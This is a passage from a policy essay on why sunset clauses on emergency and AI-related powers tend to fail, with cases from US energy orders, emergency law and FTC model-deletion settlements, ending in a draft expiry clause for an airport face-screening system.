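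The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month, would put an expiry date on a safeguard. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their systems, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress deadlocked, developers could keep releasing systems without the testing, much as work on face recognition continued when California's ban ended.

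A third kind of expiry date would have ended a ban on regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters presented the ban as a pause that would give Congress time to write national rules, but the bill did not require Congress to write any. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1, after a proposal to shorten it to five years failed.

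Neither the Cruz bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has become law. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

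## Why do expiry dates fail, and how could one be written to bind?

An expiry date restrains a power only if ending the power is about as easy as renewing it. Renewal is usually easier, often for reasons that have little to do with whether the power works. It is easiest when the officials who use a power can renew it themselves. Since May 2025, the US Department of Energy has used 90-day emergency orders to keep seven old power plants open. The department has renewed the orders all 26 times they were due to expire.

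### Why legislators renew

Legislators risk more blame for letting a power lapse than for renewing it. If an attack follows a lapse, voters may blame them even if the power would have made no difference, but few voters ever find out that a renewed power was useless. In the break-even formula, the public's loss from going without a power depends on h, the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by r, the share of the loss that the power would prevent. A politician's risk of blame depends on h and hardly at all on r. Fear of blame may explain why Australia's Parliament kept ASIO's power to question children.

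An approaching expiry date can itself create an emergency, as officials warn of a dangerous gap if the powers lapse. A government can add to the pressure by introducing its renewal bill late, as Australia's did with control orders in 2026. Supporters can also avoid a separate decision by attaching the renewal to a must-pass bill, as they did for Section 702 in December 2023.

The agency that wants to keep a power usually holds the evidence about it. This can distort the debate even if everyone is honest, because staff remember the cases where a tool helped but nobody has a list of the cases it missed, as happened in the French camera trial.

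Finally, a sunset clause can win votes for a law that would otherwise fail, which is the paradox that Berman describes. Suppose a permanent version of a bill has a 40% chance of passing, and a version that expires every three years has a 70% chance. Over 12 years, the permanent version would be in force for an expected 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 years, assuming nobody repeals it. If each renewal of the temporary version succeeds with probability p, and a lapsed law stays lapsed, its expected time in force is

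0.7 × 3 × (1 + p + p² + p³).

With p at 0.9, the power is expected to last 7.2 years, 50% longer than without the sunset clause. The clause shortens the expected time only if p is below about 0.63. Berman concludes that people who worry about civil liberties should stop accepting sunset clauses as an answer. That is good advice when renewal is nearly certain, but a clause that made renewal harder would avoid the paradox.

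### When the president renews an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which doesn't require a vote in Congress.

Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional, so Congress changed the law in 1985 to let the president veto them. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short.

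Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it with a notice. About 50 were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has continued it. Most of the 50 support economic sanctions, and Congress would probably have agreed to many of the renewals. But the Act also requires each house to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and Congress ignored that duty for decades despite the annual expiry date.

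### The 90-day power plant orders

The Department of Energy acts under a different law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order power plants to run in an emergency. In 2015 Congress limited these orders to 90 days. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that backed a court challenge to the recent orders, describes the limit as a response to "the need for restraint". The department can renew an order when it expires.

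Earlier orders were mostly short. During a Texas heat wave in 2023, for example, the department let plants exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The longest case involved two coal units in Virginia, for which the department granted several renewals on request. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) reports that the department used its emergency power in 20 events between 2000 and June 2025, 11 of them caused by weather.

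In May 2025 the department began using the power to stop plants from retiring, without a request from the grid operators. The totals below come from POWER's log, the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and announcements of two more orders in late November. All the plants burn coal except Eddystone, which burns gas and oil.

| Plant | Capacity (megawatts) | First order | Renewals by 5 December 2026 |
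|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,560 | May 2025 | 6 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | 760 | May 2025 | 6 |
| Centralia, Washington | 730 | December 2025 | 3 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | 847 | December 2025 | 3 |
| Culley, Indiana | 103 | December 2025 | 3 |
| Craig, Colorado | 446 | December 2025 | 3 |
| Stanton, Florida | 465 | June 2026 | 2 |

The latest Eddystone order runs to 18 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026). The Department of Energy announced the latest Stanton order in *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026).

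The department justifies these orders partly by the electricity that AI data centres will need. When it first ordered Stanton to stay open, the body that monitors the North American grid's reliability rated Florida at "normal risk". The department instead cited the same body's finding that planned supply growth lagged behind demand from data centres and other large users, Utility Dive reported. In court, the department's lawyers argued that it may act before an expected surge in data-centre demand, according to Michigan Public's *Feds' order to halt closure of aging Michigan coal plant is illegal* (2026).

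A forecast of growing demand can justify renewal for as long as demand keeps growing. In the sixth Campbell order, *DOE Order No. 202-26-39*, the Department of Energy found that the emergency conditions continued "both in the near and long term". By contrast, the department issued 20 orders and extensions under the same law for a cold spell in January 2026, and all had expired by 14 February. Everyone could see when the cold spell was over, as with the pandemic powers. But repeated renewal doesn't prove that an emergency is false. The department has also kept renewing its orders for Puerto Rico, which followed an island-wide blackout.

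The case for keeping the plants available also has some support. The grid operator for the Midwest issued alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025, and the operator for Pennsylvania publicly supported the first Eddystone order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that keeping plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives."

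Environmental groups reply that nothing shows Campbell was ever needed to avoid a grid emergency. Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*, reports that two of the first six plants generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, and that a third was later offline for repairs. A standby plant can be useful even if it never runs, but only if it is able to start. Craig's unit was already broken when the department ordered it to stay available, and two of its owners objected to the order. Campbell's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping that plant open, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

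### A ruling on an order that had already expired

On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the power covers only a risk of substantial harm from a shortage that needs immediate action by the department rather than by the states. Michigan's regulator and the grid operator had approved Campbell's closure after years of planning. The vote was 3–0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

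Pillard's panel was less deferential than the judges of the same court who upheld Anthropic's exclusion two weeks later. It warned that the Department of Energy's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The ruling has not closed any plants. The department renewed the Centralia order on the day of the decision and has since renewed the other six, including Campbell's on 13 November. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, reports that the department has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the court has not yet decided whether it will.

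The short time limit has even helped the department. The judges ruled 476 days after the first Campbell order, which had expired after about 90 days. By then the department had issued its sixth order for the plant. An official who can keep issuing short orders may be able to replace each one before a court rules on it, and continue this for years, whereas a permanent order would have given the challengers only one order to contest.

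### What an AI system leaves behind

Officials can switch off an AI system in minutes, but much of what they built around it will remain. The data is the most obvious part, especially if they have shared copies with other agencies.

Deleting the data does not undo what a model learned from it. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model to fit a set of examples, and those numbers stay the same after someone erases the examples. A company that improved its face recognition with a border agency's photographs could go on selling the improved version. The French camera law has this gap, because its deletion rule covers only the training images.

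Contracts can also outlast the emergency that led to them, as the NHS found with Palantir. And staff may lose the ability to do the job without the software. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if skills do fade this quickly, an agency could truthfully say after two years that it can no longer do the job without the tool.

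A 2021 settlement is a precedent for removing models as well as data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

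The FTC went further in 2023 with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed or searched innocent customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, tell outside companies to do the same, and stop using face recognition for security for five years.

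These orders show that a regulator can demand deletion of a model, but both were settlements, so no court tested the remedy. The FTC can't give such an order to a border agency. Deletion may also have done Everalbum little harm, because the company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model used none of the app's photos. A legislature that wants a model deleted should therefore require this in the original law and the contract, before anyone has time to build a successor.

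### A clause for a border-screening tool

Suppose a country's airports want to use software that compares each traveller's face with the passport photo and sends suspected impostors to an officer. The government says that terrorists are travelling on borrowed passports and that there is no time for a long trial. The legislature could agree but add the following clause.

| Draft provision | What it prevents |
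|---|---|
| 1. The border agency may use the system from 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2029. No minister may extend this period. | The executive renewing its own power |
| 2. The system must wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of genuine travellers, and no more than 1% in any age, sex or ethnic group. Officers using it must catch at least 10 more of every 100 staged impostors than officers without it. | Officials choosing the standard after seeing the results |
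| 3. On a random tenth of shifts, officers must work without the system. | Staff losing their skills |
| 4. The national auditor must stage 1,000 attempts with the system and 1,000 without it, and publish a report by 1 December 2028. If the agency withholds data, the system fails. | The agency controlling the evidence |
| 5. If the system fails, the power ends on 31 March 2029 without a vote. | Legislators renewing a failed system for fear of blame |
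| 6. If it passes, the legislature must vote on 1 March 2029, and no earlier, on a bill that contains only the renewal. | Renewal through a must-pass bill, before the evidence arrives or in a last-minute rush |
| 7. Each renewal lasts one year and needs a new report. The first needs the votes of 60% of all members, the second 70% and any later one 80%. | Renewal by habit |
| 8. When the power ends, the supplier must disable the system that day. Within 30 days, the agency and the supplier must delete the data and every model trained on it, and the auditor must check that they have. | The practice outlasting the law |

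The error limits should reflect the consequences of mistakes. If 50,000 people arrive each day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means officers stop 250 genuine travellers. At ten minutes each, these stops take about 42 hours of officers' time a day. A government that finds this too much should lower the limit before the trial starts.

The second threshold is an estimate of r, which was missing from most of the cases in the pandemic and in France. Estimating r takes a large test. Suppose officers catch 80 of every 100 impostors on their own and 90 with the software. If the auditor staged only 100 attempts with the software and 100 without it, chance could make the measured improvement anything from 0 to 20 more impostors caught per 100. With 1,000 attempts each way, the measured improvement would usually fall between 7 and 13 per 100.

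The report comes out 90 days before the vote, which gives legislators time to question the auditor and the agency time to reply. The vote comes a month before the power expires, so that airports can prepare to work without the system. A fixed date also stops the government from extending the trial early, as France did with its cameras.

The deletion rule needs an exception for records that a court requires, including those that a wrongly stopped traveller needs for a complaint. A judge could keep these under seal. The supplier should also store a copy of its model from before 1 April 2027. It could then return to that version without losing work it had done elsewhere.

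### Can a legislature bind itself?

The rising majorities come from "The Emergency Constitution", in which the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed them for states of emergency after a terrorist attack. At first, a simple majority of the legislature could extend the emergency, but each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A government could act quickly while the danger was new, but over time a smaller and smaller minority could block an extension. The model clause lengthens each step from two months to a year because a fair test of software takes longer than two months.

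Ackerman proposed a framework that ordinary politics could not easily undo. A requirement for rising majorities is much weaker in an ordinary law, because a later legislature can usually repeal it by a simple majority. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson failed to get two-thirds, so his government passed a short law that set an election date and needed only a simple majority.

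The same trick would defeat most of the model clause, because a majority could pass a new law that brought the vote forward or cancelled the test. This would still embarrass ministers, who would have to explain why they no longer wanted to meet standards they had accepted two years earlier. The legislature could also add practical obstacles by having the contract end on the same day as the power, with no option to extend it, and by budgeting no money for the system after that date. Ministers would then need a new contract and new funds as well as a new law.

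### Objections to a strict clause

The clause could end a useful tool by chance. Even in a large test, software that truly helped officers catch 11 more impostors in every 100 would fall short of the required 10 about a quarter of the time. Software that added 15 would almost never fail. The agency could improve a system that narrowly failed and ask for a new law, but impostors might get through in the meantime. A legislature that thinks this risk is too high could allow one repeat of the test within the two years.

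A strict expiry date also makes planning harder. A supplier may charge more for a contract that could end after two years, and good staff may not want to join a programme with an uncertain future. But frequent automatic renewals can be just as disruptive. The owner of the Campbell plant spent years arranging to replace it and now learns every three months whether the plant must keep running.

The objection about minority vetoes is the most serious. Under the 60% rule, 41% of members could block a tool that passed every test and that most of the country wanted, and by the third renewal 21% could. A minority might use this power to demand something unrelated, much as Trump held up Section 702 over an elections bill. Ackerman could reply that a long emergency should need broad agreement, which is persuasive when the government is detaining people without trial but less so for software that compares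 passport photos, provided the software works and officers make the decisions.

For a tool like this, it would be better to use the 60% rule once, then make the legislature either end the tool or pass a permanent law through the normal process. The thresholds, the outside test and the deletion rule would provide most of the restraint anyway.

### The case for a permanent law

Some critics would leave out the expiry date. Writing about the PATRIOT Act, National Review challenged opponents to name a provision that was proper only as a reaction to a crisis. These critics argue that a power justified all the time should be permanent, so that the police, courts and public know what the law is, and that the legislature should spend its effort on good rules and strong oversight.

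Tribe and Gudridge (2004) are also wary of special arrangements for emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, they criticise the "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" that follows a disaster. A temporary AI law could similarly lead officials to expect that they can deploy first and meet the ordinary standards later.

Permanent oversight can also work faster than an expiry date. An inspector who can read the logs and suspend a system might stop a faulty border tool in its first week, whereas under the model clause it would run for two years. The best law would therefore also give the auditor that power.

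The strongest argument for keeping the expiry date is that governments can weaken oversight bodies. The US oversight board that reviewed Section 702 lost its quorum in January 2025, and the surveillance continued. If the law had been permanent, Congress would not have had to respond. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that expiry dates force Congress to legislate and make more of its members learn about intelligence programmes.

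A permanent law could address this by making the power depend on oversight. If the auditor's post were empty for more than 60 days, or the agency refused access to the logs, the border system would have to stop until the post was filled or access was granted. This would give ministers who wanted the system a reason to keep an auditor in place.
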